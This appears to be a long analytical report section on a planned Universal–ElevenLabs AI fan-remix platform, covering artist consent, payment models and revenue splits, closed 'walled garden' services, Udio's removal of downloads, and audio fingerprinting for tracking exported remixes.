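A singer might be happy with remixes of her own songs but not want to appear in a mashup with a former bandmate or with someone facing criminal charges. A solo remix can't raise this problem, so permission for remixes shouldn't automatically include mashups.

With 100 participating artists there are 4,950 possible pairs, but each artist is in only 99 of them, few enough to review once. If an artist approves everyone on the list in January and 50 more artists join in June, the platform has to decide whether her approval covers the newcomers. A block list takes less work than an approved list, but it pairs her by default with artists she hasn't approved, which repeats the opt-out problem on a smaller scale.

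If one singer leaves and the platform deletes their mashups with another singer, the second singer also loses the plays from those mashups.

#### Bundled or separate

Udio's four modes divide these uses fairly clearly. Besides Reimagine and Create, there will be a Remix mode, which changes the style of an existing recording, and a Cover mode, which produces one artist's song in the style of another. A singer could sensibly accept Remix and refuse the other three. Music In Africa's *Kobalt partners AI music platform Udio on new licensed creation tools* reports that the companies also distinguish licensed compositions from "artist-approved vocal models".

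ElevenLabs and Universal have not said whether artists will make one choice for all fan features or a separate choice for each. Separate choices protect artists better but make the service less consistent. A fan who can remix one song, only slow down the next and do nothing with a third may find the platform confusing. The operators will therefore be tempted to offer artists a few standard packages of permissions.

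### What Universal has promised

Universal made its clearest commitment on artist consent on 13 October 2025, eleven months before the ElevenLabs agreement. In a staff memo, printed in full in Music Business Worldwide's *Sir Lucian Grainge on UMG’s AI policy*, Lucian Grainge wrote that Universal would "NOT license any model that uses an artist's voice" unless the artist consents. The same condition applies to models that build "new songs" out of an artist's earlier ones. He added that teams across the company would take AI products directly to artists and their representatives.

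All four of the platform's announced features seem to fall under that promise. The vocal feature probably uses somebody's voice, and the others make new versions of existing songs, though a slowed-down copy is arguably not a "new song".

The memo leaves a bigger gap on training. It would not require anyone to ask a singer before Universal let ElevenLabs train a general model on her albums, as long as the model neither copied her voice nor reproduced her songs. Complete Music Update's *Lucian Grainge says artist consent will be sought on AI deals* (2025) pointed this out the next day and argued that Grainge had mainly listed cases where his lawyers already knew they needed consent. Imitating a voice probably involves the artist's personality rights, and most publishing contracts require a songwriter's approval before the publisher allows an adaptation.

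That criticism seems right, although the promise still has some value because a singer with an old, vague contract can now quote the chief executive to her label. But a memo to staff is not a contract, and Universal could presumably change the policy.

Michael Nash gave more detail two weeks later, when Universal settled with Udio. Rolling Stone's *Why the Biggest Record Company Is Teaming Up With the AI-Music Company* reported that users of the joint service would only be able to work with songs whose creators had opted in. Nash said some artists would not want to be in the "first wave" and others definitely would. He promised participants "enormous control over the parameters around that interaction".

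Nash was more careful about training, saying Universal's approach was "really around where we have rights and the ability to convey our content". That refers to music the company can legally license, which may include music by people it has not asked. A Universal source told the magazine that the company had no intention of offering its entire catalogue for training and that a "very rigorous process of clearance" was under way. Clearance could mean asking artists or having lawyers read contracts.

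In early 2026, Nash again spoke of going to artists "for their support to opt-in", in Billboard's *UMG's Chief Digital Officer Talks Udio Deal, Suno Lawsuit* (2026). He thought the request would not be very compelling if the service let creations leave the platform. On the day of the Spotify agreement in May, Grainge said, "Name and likeness, voice are all opt in." *Lucian Grainge draws UMG's AI line* (Wieduwilt, 2026) treats this as a firm line. Grainge's list does not include the songs themselves. He may have left them out because everyone already understood that artists would choose whether to offer them, or because a different rule applies to them.

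These statements make it quite likely that Universal will ask artists before fans can remix their songs on the ElevenLabs platform, and very likely that it will ask before fans can use their voices. They give much less reason to expect it to ask before artists' music is used for training. In June, Complete Music Update's *As majors sign more and more AI deals, creator organisations come together* (2026) reported that none of the three majors was seeking general consent before licensing music for training.

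### How ElevenLabs' earlier partners asked

ElevenLabs' 2025 agreements with Merlin and Kobalt used opt-in for the permission that Universal's promises leave out, training.

"Opt-in" meant different things in the Merlin and Kobalt agreements. Billboard reported that all of Merlin's deals are opt-in, but the member, a label or distributor, makes that choice. A band on a Merlin label had a say only if its contract gave it one or the label chose to consult it. Kobalt emailed its signees about the deal, so its writers could decide for themselves.

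The rule that excluded songs with outside owners also helped ElevenLabs and its partners avoid most disputes between owners. On a fan platform, the same rule would shut out many current hits. It is also unclear from the published accounts whether a song shared by three Kobalt writers stays out if one of them declines.

Kobalt's safeguards ruled out recognisable output, so ElevenLabs can't simply reuse these consents for the new platform. It would have to ask writers for a different consent, and a writer who agreed before might well refuse.

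### How many songs would be left

Consent requirements multiply. Suppose a song has one performer and three writers, all four must agree, and each agrees independently with a probability of 0.7. The 0.7 is an assumption, as nobody has published acceptance rates. The song is available with a probability of

$$0.7^4 \approx 0.24$$

A mashup of two such songs, with eight different people, is possible with a probability of

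$$0.7^8 \approx 0.06$$

Although most people said yes, fans could use only about a quarter of the songs and one in seventeen of the mashups. Each person's probability of agreeing would have to be about 0.84 for half the songs to be available, and about 0.92 for half the mashups.

These assumptions are crude, and changing them one at a time moves the results a long way.

| Change to the example | Song available | Mashup available |
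|---|---:|---:|
| None | 24% | 6% |
| Silence counts as yes | 66% | 43% |
| The label decides for the performer | 34% | 12% |
| Any one writer can license the composition | 68% | 46% |
| Two writers have outside publishers | 6% | 0.4% |
| Willing people tend to work together | 40% | 16% |

The row on silence shows a hypothetical case in which 70% of people say yes, 10% say no and 20% never reply. Under opt-out, silence counts as a yes, so each person has a 0.9 probability of being included. This nearly triples the number of songs without changing anyone's mind, which helps explain why a company might prefer opt-out.

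If the performer's contract already lets the label license remixes, only the three writers have to agree. The same 34% would apply to a new interpretation that uses a neutral synthetic voice and needs no rights in the recording.

The rule on co-owners makes an even larger difference. In the United States, one co-owner of a composition can generally license it non-exclusively without asking the others, as long as they all share the proceeds and have not agreed otherwise. If only one of three writers has to agree, the chance of getting permission from the writers is 97%, and the performer becomes the main obstacle. But 97% is closer to an upper limit than a forecast, because publishers normally license only their own shares, and a service that overrode two of a song's three writers would have trouble claiming that songwriters participate. In Britain and many other countries, all the co-owners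 have to agree, so a global platform could not rely on the American rule.

A song is less likely to be available if some of its writers are at other publishers, because Universal can't give permission for them. The table assumes that two of the three writers have different outside publishers and that each publisher has a 50% chance of signing with the platform, which lowers the song's chance of being available from 24% to 6%. If both writers were at the same outside publisher, the chance would be 12%. ElevenLabs could therefore gain more from an agreement with another large publisher than from a long campaign to persuade individual Universal writers.

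People also don't decide independently. A singer and her regular co-writers may share a manager or talk to each other. The last row shows a case where 60% of songs come from circles in which each person agrees with a probability of 0.9, and the other 40% from circles where the probability is 0.4. The average is still 0.7, but people who agree are more often on the same songs, so fewer songs are blocked by one person's refusal. Two songs from willing circles could form a mashup 43% of the time. Fans would find it easy to combine songs from a scene that likes AI and almost impossible to combine songs from one that doesn't. Two songs by the same four people need only four consents in total, so an artist's own back catalogue may be the easiest place to start.

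The same calculation applies when people withdraw their consent. If 5% of the people who agreed withdrew each year, independently of each other, the platform would lose about 19% of its songs and a third of its mashups annually. This gives ElevenLabs a good commercial reason to ask for consent that lasts several years, which artists have an equally good reason to resist.

### Does taking part protect artists?

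Universal's case for services like this one is that participation gives artists control that they otherwise lack. Nobody at the company has set the argument out formally, but it seems to need five premises:

1. Fans can use a song only after the people behind it have agreed.
2. Those people know what they are agreeing to.
3. They can refuse without suffering for it.
4. Everyone with a serious stake in the song gets a say.
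5. Taking part leaves them better off than staying out.

Universal's public promises support the claim about agreement for remixes and voices, but the objection concerns everything else. The organisations behind the June letter want artists and songwriters to consent "actively and specifically" to any use connected with AI, including training, and they reject default opt-ins. A spokesperson for the IFPI, which represents record companies worldwide, replied that its members "have sued infringers, pushed for legislation, and developed new licensing models", as Music Business Worldwide reported. That is true, but the letter was about labels, not AI companies, as Complete Music Update also pointed out. Annabella Coldrick, who runs the Music Managers Forum in Britain, said managers were "simply requesting the same courtesy" from labels that labels demand from AI companies.

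A label could argue that tracing every writer and performer on millions of old recordings would take years, and that unlicensed companies would keep operating in the meantime. This is a better reply than the IFPI's, and it is somewhat persuasive for training, which needs a lot of music. But it hardly applies to a fan platform, which can open with a few hundred popular songs whose creators are easy to find.

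Whether artists will know what they are agreeing to depends on documents that are not public. According to the letter, requests should state the rights involved, the permitted uses, the safeguards, the duration and how to withdraw. Manatt's *What UMG’s AI Partnerships with Udio and Stability AI Mean for Artists* advises artists to think about creative controls before they opt in, and to keep watching afterwards because their priorities may change. Nash's "enormous control" could meet those demands if it means separate settings, but not if it means a single box labelled "AI experiences".

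New artists seem least free to refuse. According to the letter, labels now present AI clauses to them "as a standard condition of signing". A 19-year-old with one viral song probably can't strike out the clause, as a star can, and may not have a lawyer who notices it. Artists can also face indirect pressure to join, because if fans enjoy remixing and the platform promotes the songs they remix, those who stay out lose some attention to those who joined. Nash described reluctance as normal, which is encouraging, but the letter's signatories want a public commitment, and Universal does not appear to have made one.

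The Music Artists Coalition, an American group founded by the manager Irving Azoff, raised the problem of shared songs as soon as Universal licensed Udio. Complete Music Update's *Artists must have creative control in AI deals* (2025) lists the group's questions, including what happens when a song's writers or performers disagree. Universal does not seem to have answered publicly. Letting any one of them refuse would shrink the catalogue, as in the example above, while majority rule could put a songwriter's most personal lyric in a novelty remix that she voted against.

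Session musicians have less say. Their union, the American Federation of Musicians, sued Universal and Warner in June 2026, alleging that the labels had licensed members' recordings to Suno and Udio without paying or crediting the players. In October it started a campaign for consent, credit and compensation, before it was due to resume contract talks with Universal, Sony, Warner and Disney's Hollywood Records on 3 November. The Trichordist's *Human Made, Human Paid* (2026) supports the union, arguing that owning a recording does not give a label the performer's right of publicity, even when the musician was working for hire.

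That argument is strong for a famous guitarist with an unmistakable tone but weaker for the third violin in a string section, whom no listener could identify. Individual vetoes would also be nearly unworkable for such players. Adding five session players to the example, each with the same 0.7 probability of consenting, would reduce the song's availability from 24% to 4%. A collective agreement seems more realistic, because the union could negotiate one set of conditions for all its members. However, a violinist who objects to AI altogether would be bound by what her colleagues accepted.

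Nash argued that artists are better off inside the platform by comparing it with the present, in which he said there was "no control" and "very little economic participation". He cited research by Pex, a company that tracks music online, showing that users had already sped up, slowed down, remixed or mashed up 30 to 40% of the music on social media. By this argument, fans will alter music anyway, so artists may as well set some rules and earn something from it.

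Ron Gubitz, who runs the Music Artists Coalition, objected that without fair pay, participation "isn't partnership; it's just permission". Joining also gives artists control only over what happens on the platform. It doesn't remove sped-up clips posted elsewhere, and the people who make those clips mostly want to post them where their friends will see them. Artists gain control over this kind of editing only to the extent that fans move from free tools to a licensed one with more rules.

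## How artists and songwriters might be paid

Mati Staniszewski promised that artists and songwriters on the platform would be "fairly compensated", but neither company has published a rate or a formula. There are a limited number of ways to pay them, and the two companies' other agreements show which ones they have already accepted.

### Five ways to pay

A payment scheme has to set how much money goes to music, and then how to divide it among songs. Most contracts combine several methods.

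With a fixed fee, ElevenLabs would pay Universal a set sum for the licence, however much fans used it. Such a sum is often an advance, which Universal would keep, but it would get no further royalties until its songs had earned that much. A large label can use its bargaining power to charge a high fixed fee before anyone has made a remix, because a service for remixing hits can't open without hits. But the fee isn't tied to particular songs. If Universal received an advance of $20 million and fans' remixes earned only $12 million in royalties, the remaining $8 million wouldn't belong to any particular artist, and Universal could keep it unless its contracts or policies required it to share.

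Shares in an AI company raise the same problem. Music Business Worldwide reported that Universal, Sony and Warner have invested in Stability AI. Universal and ElevenLabs announced no such stake. One precedent for sharing the gains with artists is Universal's Spotify stock. When Taylor Swift signed with Universal in 2018, she said it had agreed to share the proceeds of any sale of that stock with its artists, without using the money to pay down their debts to the label.

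A training payment goes to the people whose songs a company uses to train a model. STIM, the Swedish collecting society, has designed a licence for this, according to *AI Music With Major-Label Support*. It pays songwriters even if no fan picks their work, but it can also pay as much for a useless song as for a valuable one, which gives rightsholders a reason to pad the dataset with alternative takes and forgotten B-sides.

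If artists are paid per creation or per play, people have a reason to fake that activity. Deezer found that up to 85% of streams of fully AI-generated tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, according to eWeek's *Spotify, UMG Deal Sets Up Paid AI Music Remix Tool*. The Next Web's *From AI deals to streaming fraud* reported that the first criminal case over AI streaming fraud ended in a guilty plea. Payment per creation also raises the question of drafts, since a fan may generate twenty versions to get one she likes. If every draft counts, artists earn more from a worse model because fans need more attempts. Counting only the versions that fans save or play would avoid paying more for a worse model.

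If artists receive a share of subscription revenue, their income depends on the success of the service. They would earn nothing from subscriptions if ElevenLabs gave the platform away for a year to attract users. To guard against this, labels often also ask for a minimum payment per subscriber. They also have to watch how the service defines revenue. In 2024 Spotify began treating its American Premium plan as a bundle of music and audiobooks, which reduced what it owed songwriters.

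The last method is payment by estimated influence, which would divide the money according to how much each song shaped a particular output. This is probably closest to what most people would call fair, but it is by far the hardest to carry out because someone has to estimate each song's influence.

### What comparable agreements pay

The most detailed terms on record come from ElevenLabs' agreement with Kobalt, which told its songwriters in 2025 that they would split a pool of royalties in proportion to the number of songs each had in the training data. A source told Billboard that the companies would weight these shares by "digital proxies", meaning a song's popularity on other platforms, but declined to name the measures. Merlin's terms were reportedly similar.

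Suppose two writers share a $100,000 pool, one with 90 obscure songs and the other with 10 hits. If the pool is divided by number of songs, they get $90,000 and $10,000. If the weighting counts each hit as 20 obscure songs, they get about $31,000 and $69,000, but they can't check those amounts without seeing the proxies.

Under the Kobalt formula, a songwriter earns the same regardless of what users generate. That makes some sense for background music, where it is hard to tell which songs the model drew on, and it keeps bots on the service itself from inflating anyone's share. It would be an odd choice as the main method for a fan platform, because an artist would earn nothing extra if fans remixed their single a million times.

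Under Universal's agreement with Udio, participating artists and writers will receive money for both training and the model's outputs, a source close to the deal told Billboard. Ed Newton-Rex, who runs Fairly Trained, a non-profit that campaigns for licensed training data, welcomed this in Music Business Worldwide's *The settlement between Universal and Udio is a win for musicians everywhere*. He stressed that musicians would earn something from training as well as when their music was "the obvious basis of the output". The companies have not disclosed the amounts. If Universal's music also trains an ElevenLabs model, Universal would presumably ask for a training payment there too.

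Warner's chief executive, Robert Kyncl, told staff that the company's artists and songwriters would share in Suno's subscription revenue, according to Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters* (2026). He said this was the first time artists and songwriters would earn money from people making music as well as from people listening to it.

ElevenLabs has not published the payout structure for ElevenMusic. Royalties depend on listener engagement and the platform's revenue, according to a report cited by PYMNTS. Billboard could not establish whether the Kobalt formula still applied after the app's relaunch in April 2026. ElevenLabs has paid creators more than $11 million through its voice library, but those payments were for voices and give little indication of what a song would earn.

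#### New money or a bigger slice

Spotify promised in May that its paid add-on would bring artists income "on top of what they already earn". Under the plan described by the Financial Times, remix royalties would go to the artists behind the original songs. That rule alone would pay nothing to a singer whose voice a fan had imitated on another singer's song. Hypebot's *Believe, TuneCore Artists Can Opt Into Spotify’s AI Remix Tool* (2026) noted that the rates and the division of revenue were still undisclosed in October.

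Gustav Söderström described the money a little differently in September, saying that a fan's remix "actually increases the share of the streaming pool that you get", Music Business Worldwide reported. The streaming pool is the money from ordinary listening, which Spotify divides largely by plays. If remixes draw on that pool and the add-on fees don't go into it, artists whose songs are remixed will gain at the expense of other artists. For example, if $1 million covers 250 million plays, each play earns 0.4 cents. Adding 10 million remix plays would cut the rate to about 0.385 cents, and an artist with no remixes would earn almost 4% less for the same number of plays.

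The add-on fees could more than fill that gap. If 1% of Spotify's 293 million subscribers paid $4.50 a month, that would bring in about $13 million a month before Spotify took its share. PPC Land's *Kobalt songwriters gain paid Spotify remix income in publishing side deal* cites research in which roughly 20% of subscribers said they would pay extra for enhanced features, though people tend to overstate in surveys what they would actually spend.

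Universal removed its music from TikTok in 2024 partly over dilution, because TikTok wanted to pay AI-generated content on the same basis as artists' music. Michael Nash told Billboard that this was "a hill we would die on". Fan remixes differ because a real artist gets the money, but they could still shrink the share of the pool that goes to a singer who stays out of Spotify's tool. The ElevenLabs platform should avoid this problem if it has its own subscription and its creations stay on it, since it has no existing pool to dilute.

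Söderström pitched the tool to artists from the 1980s and 1990s, who now have to hope that another artist covers or remixes their songs. The pitch seems to be working better on these artists, who have less to lose if they have no new record to protect. One of the Financial Times' sources said current stars have been harder to sign up than some veteran acts.

### Crediting a song and crediting a model

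When a fan picks a song to remix, the platform can identify which song to credit because its software has to load the file. It can log the track, stems and seconds used, and base payments on that log. This also works for a cover, even if the result contains no sound from the original recording. For a mashup, the companies still have to negotiate how much each song counts, and could, for instance, agree on equal shares.

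If ElevenLabs trained the model behind the remix on a million songs, all of them may have shaped the new drum part a little, and no log records how much. The direct way to measure one song's influence would be to retrain the model without it and see how the output changes. Doing this for every song would take a million training runs, and most of the measured effects would be close to zero. Some would also be misleading. If the dataset contained both a studio and a live version of a ballad, the model could learn the same tune from either one. Removing just one would then change very little, and both might earn nothing.

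Comparing the finished audio with existing recordings takes much less computation. Universal and Sony plan to use technology from SoundPatrol, which turns recordings into embeddings (lists of numbers, like voiceprints) and looks for generated audio related to an original. *AI Music With Major-Label Support* gives no error rate for this technology. A method like this could work well for catching copies but still be a poor way to divide money, because two songs can sound alike without one having influenced the other.

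The timbre scores from Kim and colleagues' test of MixAudio, 0.92 for a stem and its own prompt and 0.66 for unrelated clips, show how large the difficulty is. Suppose a service compared a new guitar part with 1,000 clips, one of which was the true source, and paid each clip in proportion to its score. The true source would receive

$$\frac{0.92}{0.92 + 999 \times 0.66} \approx 0.14\%$$

An equal split would give it 0.1%, so the measurement would hardly have helped. The service could pay only for clips that score above a cutoff, but then it would have to decide how many false matches and missed sources to accept.

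Logging did much better in the same research. The search found one unlogged copy among 994 stems, a known miss rate of about 0.1%, although it would not have caught subtler influence. A platform that pays mainly for the songs fans choose could still probably get the credits right almost every time. It could pay for training separately, using a rough formula like Kobalt's, without claiming to know which song influenced each part of the music.

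### An invented month on the platform

All the numbers in this example are invented, including the percentages.

The platform has 100,000 subscribers who each pay $10 a month, so it takes in $1 million a month. ElevenLabs keeps 40% and passes the other 60%, or $600,000, to rightsholders. Fans make 5 million creations a month, an average of 50 each, so rightsholders receive $0.12 per creation.

One of them is a mashup of two songs by different performers. The songs split the 12 cents equally, at 6 cents each. The recording gets 75% of that, or 4.5 cents, and the composition gets 1.5 cents. Each performer's contract pays a royalty of 25% on the recording's share:

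$$0.12 \times \frac{1}{2} \times 0.75 \times 0.25 = 0.01125$$

Each performer therefore earns about 1.1 cents. A remix of one song would earn its performer 2.25 cents, so a singer would need about 44,000 such remixes to make $1,000.

Subscribers pay an average of 20 cents per creation. For the mashup, those 20 cents go to:

| Recipient | Cents |
|---|---:|
| ElevenLabs | 8.00 |
| The two labels, after artist royalties | 6.75 |
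| The songwriters and publishers of both songs | 3.00 |
| The two performers | 2.25 |

The 40% for ElevenLabs may not be generous. At the list price of its Music API, 8 cents buys about 32 seconds of music. ElevenLabs's own costs must be lower than the list price, since a subscriber who uses the full ElevenMusic allowance pays less than 3 cents a track. But the platform could still be expensive to run if fans generate many drafts.

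#### Keeping each subscriber's money separate

The example pools everyone's money and pays the same for every creation. The platform could instead divide each subscriber's $6 among the songs that person used, which streaming companies call a "user-centric" method. The total would still be $600,000, but a performer's income from a mashup would depend on which subscriber made it.

| Creations by the subscriber that month | Pooled | Separate |
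|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1.1 cents | 56 cents |
| 50 | 1.1 cents | 1.1 cents |
| 600 | 1.1 cents | 0.09 cents |

With pooling, a fan who makes 600 creations directs $72 to the songs she uses, although only $6 of her subscription goes to music. The other $66 comes from casual users' subscriptions. Compared with separate accounts, pooling would pay more to artists with a few obsessive fans and less to artists whom many people remix once.

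Separate accounts are also much harder to game. Outsiders probably can't upload their own tracks to a platform that Universal supplies, so manipulation is more likely to come from fans. Suppose the 1,000 members of a fan club agree to raise their monthly remixes of their favourite singer's songs from 50 each to 500. With pooling, the money for her songs rises from $6,000 to about $55,000, and everyone else's songs lose the $49,000 difference. With separate accounts, it stays at $6,000 however many remixes they make.

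Separate accounts leave money unassigned when subscribers create nothing. If 20,000 of them don't use the app for a month, the companies need another rule for dividing $120,000. A single idle click can also send a subscriber's whole $6 to a song they didn't like. Separate accounts still seem the better choice for a platform with a flat monthly price, because generating another remix costs a fan nothing extra.

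### How labels share the money

Even if ElevenLabs pays Universal well, an artist's income depends on how much of that money Universal passes on. This is the most contentious part of how artists would be paid, and the artist royalty in the example obscures it.

Some artists might receive nothing for years. A label normally keeps an artist's royalties until it has recovered the advance and other costs it charged to the artist's account. A singer who still owed $200,000 would need almost 9 million solo remixes at 2.25 cents each to clear the balance, more than all the fans in the example make in a month. When Universal settled with Udio, the Music Artists Coalition asked whether settlement money would reach artists or be used to pay down such balances, according to Music Business Worldwide's *UMG’s Udio deal prompts questions from Irving Azoff*. It also asked what percentages artists, labels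 and AI companies would get.

The June 2026 open letter coordinated by the European Music Managers Alliance turned that second question into a demand. Its signatories also insist that AI income "cannot be considered a general label asset". The IFPI replied that its members were building licensing models "that return revenue to artists and songwriters", as Music Business Worldwide's *Irving Azoff’s Music Artists Coalition among 31 groups warning against misuse* reported, but it gave no percentages. Universal has a reason to keep ElevenLabs' rate secret, since the next AI company would refuse to pay more, but that doesn't justify hiding how Universal divides the money with its artists. It could announce that performers get a quarter, or half, without revealing what ElevenLabs paid.

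The performer's share could be a quarter or a half, because many contracts pay more when a label licenses a recording than when it sells copies. In 2010 a US appeals court held that downloads of Eminem's early records counted as licences, which entitled the production company that had discovered him to 50% of the label's receipts. The label, part of Universal, had been paying the lower rate for sales. Labels have rewritten many contracts since, but a performer with an old contract containing such a clause could argue that fan remixes are licensed uses too. If that argument succeeded, the 1.1 cents would double.

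Songwriters have a separate dispute over how money is split between recordings and songs. In streaming, recordings get roughly 80% and songs 20%, a ratio that grew out of the CD business. Complete Music Update (2025) reported that the European Composer and Songwriter Alliance fears labels will "replicate the licensing model of streaming" in AI services. Kobalt tried to prevent this by including a clause in its ElevenLabs deal that values its songs as highly as any label's or publisher's. David Israelite, who heads the American music publishers' association, has argued that in an AI model the song is "just as valuable, if not more" than the recording.

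Performers and songwriters have opposing interests in how income is split between recordings and compositions. In the example, changing the split from 75/25 to 50/50 would raise each composition's income from the mashup from 1.5 cents to 3 and lower each performer's from 1.1 cents to 0.75. Universal also has a stake in the split, even when it controls both the recording and the composition. If its label keeps 75% of a recording's income and its publishing arm keeps 20% of a composition's, Universal retains about 3.7 cents from one song in the mashup at 75/25 and 2.85 cents at 50/50.

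Songwriters have the strongest case for a larger share when fans make new interpretations. A bossa nova cover may contain no sound from the original record, so giving the recording 75% would be hard to justify unless the software imitates the singer's voice. A large share for the recording is easier to justify in a remix. A fair scheme would probably need different splits for different features.

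Session musicians may also have a claim. The American Federation of Musicians is suing Universal and Warner under the "new use" provision of its union contract, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Musicians’ union sues UMG and Warner Music*. Such provisions generally require a further payment when a label uses a recording in a way the original session fee didn't cover. In an amended complaint of 24 July, the union accuses the labels of breaching that contract, Music Business Worldwide's *US musicians’ union files amended lawsuit against Universal and Warner* reported. If the union wins, a licence for fan remixes could also require Universal to pay the guitarist and the string section, who get nothing in the example.

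## What fans may keep, share and own

What a remix earns depends partly on where people can play it. Suppose Anna rewrites the words of a ballad for a friend's wedding and has the platform turn it into a bossa nova. She might want four different permissions:

1. To play the song inside the app.
2. To share it with other users of the app.
3. To download it as a file she can keep.
4. To publish or sell it elsewhere, for instance on YouTube or Spotify.

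Having one of these permissions does not mean a fan has the others. The app could let Anna keep a file for private use but not post it, or let her publish to Spotify without giving her a file. Her permission to keep the song may also not last, because the app could delete it if she stops paying or the singer withdraws.

The announcement does not settle what fans may keep, share or own. The day it appeared, The Next Web asked who would own a fan's creation, how anyone could license it to others and whether it could go on a streaming service.

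### Universal's case for a closed service

Universal clearly prefers, in general, a "walled garden", a closed service in which people can play with AI music but cannot take it out. Michael Nash argued for this model in an interview with Billboard in early 2026, saying that not every AI music service was planning one, but "the ones that we're supporting" were. He spoke more than seven months before the ElevenLabs agreement, so this isn't a promise about the new platform, but it makes a ban on downloads the most likely outcome.

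Nash's argument comes down to three premises:

1. Versions that leave the service compete with the artist's own recordings.
2. Artists would not join a service that let them leave.
3. Keeping creations inside prevents the competition.

#### Do exported versions compete with the artist?

Nash said that services without a walled garden use artists' content and brands to make derivatives that compete with those artists on other platforms. This argument is convincing for a slowed-down copy but much less so for Anna's wedding song. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people play each on YouTube. The slowed copy might replace 600 plays of the original and prompt 100 new ones, a net loss of 500. The wedding song might replace 5 plays and prompt 50, a net gain of 45.

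If YouTube paid the original artist for every play of the slowed copy, the artist would lose little or nothing. Universal has accepted a similar arrangement for Spotify's planned tool, although Spotify is also one of the places where Nash said exported derivatives would compete. Universal may therefore worry less about versions leaving the app than about plays that nobody counts or pays for.

Sharing can also promote a song. Kristin Robinson, who interviewed Nash, pointed out that while Universal's music was off TikTok during the companies' 2024 dispute, Olivia Rodrigo kept promoting her songs there with remixes fans had made and posted, which were still up. Nash didn't disagree, and said Universal understood how important access to TikTok was to its artists.

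#### Would artists refuse to join?

Nash said that asking artists to opt in to an open service would not have been "a very compelling pitch". He probably knows Universal's artists better than any outsider, but he offered no figures, and he was defending a position his company had already taken.

Suno is the obvious counterexample, because it lets subscribers download songs and Warner, BMG and Believe have all licensed it. However, those companies' decisions are weak evidence of what their singers would have chosen. Suno has also moved some way toward Universal's position. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music, BMG* (2026), it has capped monthly downloads and committed to watermarking and fingerprinting its audio. That hasn't been enough for Universal. When Robinson asked whether the lack of a walled garden was why Universal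 had not settled with Suno, Nash was careful because of the lawsuit but more or less said yes.

A closed service may not persuade the biggest stars to join either. Music Business Worldwide reported that current stars have been slow to join Spotify's tool, even though Spotify and Universal have been meeting artists individually. In October, Rodrigo called using AI in her own music a "hard line". She was not talking about fan remixes, but an artist who feels that way may object to the remix itself, even if it never leaves the service.

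#### Does keeping creations inside work?

A service can leave out the download button, but anyone can still record the sound it plays. A three-minute remix takes three minutes to capture with a cable or a second phone. The copy will sound slightly worse, which hardly matters for a clip on social media.

Copying from inside the computer is also possible. Universal and Sony allege in their suit against Suno that the company bypassed YouTube's protections against downloading. Suno has admitted that it obtained training audio from YouTube with YT-DLP, a free program, though it disputes the labels' standing to bring the claim. If a start-up can copy audio from YouTube with free software, some fans will manage to copy a remix.

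Universal could reply that even an imperfect barrier would limit bulk uploading, since most people won't bother to record a song in real time and those who do are unlikely to do it a thousand times. That seems right, but it is less reassuring about what artists probably fear most, a single embarrassing clip that spreads widely, because one person with a cable could record it.

A ban on posting also gives fans less reason to switch from free editing software, so more remixing will stay outside the platform the stricter it is. A closed app would let Anna play the song through a speaker at the reception, but not add it to the wedding video.

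### What happened at Udio

Udio is the best test so far because it switched from an open service to a closed one while people were using it. Before October 2025, subscribers could download the songs they generated. Universal and Udio then settled their lawsuit and announced a licensed service for 2026 that would keep creations inside a walled garden. Nash told Billboard that the new direction came largely from Udio. Its chief executive, Andrew Sanchez, wanted to settle and change course, and the two companies discussed about five ideas before choosing a product for "super fans".

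Udio removed downloads before the new service launched. Users could no longer put songs on streaming services or use them in personal content, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Firm Udio Angers Users as Universal Deal Restricts Songs* (2025). The change angered subscribers. One wrote on Reddit that removing the download button was "absolutely unbelievable" and that people felt hurt and frustrated.

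Udio partly relented by restoring downloads for 48 hours from 3 November 2025. Users could save songs they had already made, on the terms that had applied before the change. This addressed the worst grievance, the loss of finished work, for users who were online during those 48 hours, but it didn't help people who had paid for a year's subscription in order to release music.

The anger of Udio's subscribers is limited evidence against the ElevenLabs platform, because they were mostly making original songs and had bought a service with downloads. Fans who join a closed remix app know the rules from the start and lose nothing they had before. Udio's experience does suggest that ElevenLabs should hesitate to offer downloads unless it is sure it can keep offering them.

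In July 2026 Udio adopted digital rights management (DRM) for its streams, according to Advanced Television's *Udio chooses BuyDRM to protect AI music platform* (2026). DRM encrypts the audio, and the player needs a key from a licence server to decode it. Udio's version works with the systems built into Google, Apple and Microsoft products. This makes it much harder to save the file from a web browser, but people can still record the audio through a cable from the headphone socket.

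Udio's licensed service is late. In September 2026 Warner's Robert Kyncl listed Udio among the partners that had not yet launched their fan products, Axios reported. Лубнина wrote in November that Udio was promising to launch in 2027, and that everything fans made would apparently stay on the platform. Grainge expects the partnerships with Udio and Klay to bring in substantial revenue from 2027, according to Digimuziek's *Universal-baas heeft de blues ‘AI-slop vervuilt de hitlijsten’* (2026). Sony is suing Udio over 30,000 songs, The Next Web reported. More than a year after Udio closed its doors, it is not known whether fans will pay for the service that was supposed to make up for it.

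### How to find a remix that has got out

If fans are going to record songs anyway, Universal will want to find the copies. The usual tool is an audio fingerprint, a compact description of a recording that software can look up in a database. The method that Avery Wang published in 2003 for the song-recognition service Shazam is a good illustration:

1. The software measures how much energy the recording has at each frequency, moment by moment.
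2. It keeps only the strongest peaks, which tend to survive compression and background noise.
3. It links peaks that are close together and stores each pair as two frequencies and the time between them.
4. To identify an unknown clip, it looks up the clip's pairs. If many of them occur in one song, in the same order and with the same spacing, that song is the match.

A house remix that keeps the original vocal at its original speed usually still contains many of the vocal's pairs under the new drums. A mashup may match two songs at once. Re-recording through a phone doesn't do much to prevent a match, because the method was designed to work on phone recordings made in noisy bars.

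Changing the speed does help. Take a pair of peaks at 1,000 and 1,500 Hz that are 0.4 seconds apart. If a fan plays the song at 80% speed, they move to 800 and 1,200 Hz, 0.5 seconds apart, and a simple lookup fails. A better system can use quantities that don't change with speed:

$$\frac{1500}{1000} = \frac{1200}{800} = 1.5 \qquad\quad 1000 \times 0.4 = 800 \times 0.5 = 400$$

Time-stretching defeats the second of these. The peaks stay at 1,000 and 1,500 Hz but are now 0.5 seconds apart, so the product is 500. The system must then try a range of possible tempos, which takes more computing and produces more false matches.

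A new interpretation is even harder to identify because it contains no sound from the record. Software can compare the sequence of notes instead, allowing for a different key and tempo, but many songs have similar melodies and chords. A search based on the original ballad might also miss Anna's bossa nova version.

ElevenLabs could catch it more easily by fingerprinting every creation as soon as the platform generates it, and storing the fingerprint with a record of the song and the account. An exported copy would then match the fingerprint of Anna's version, however little it sounded like the ballad. ElevenLabs promised Kobalt fingerprints and watermarks in 2025, so it presumably has the tools.

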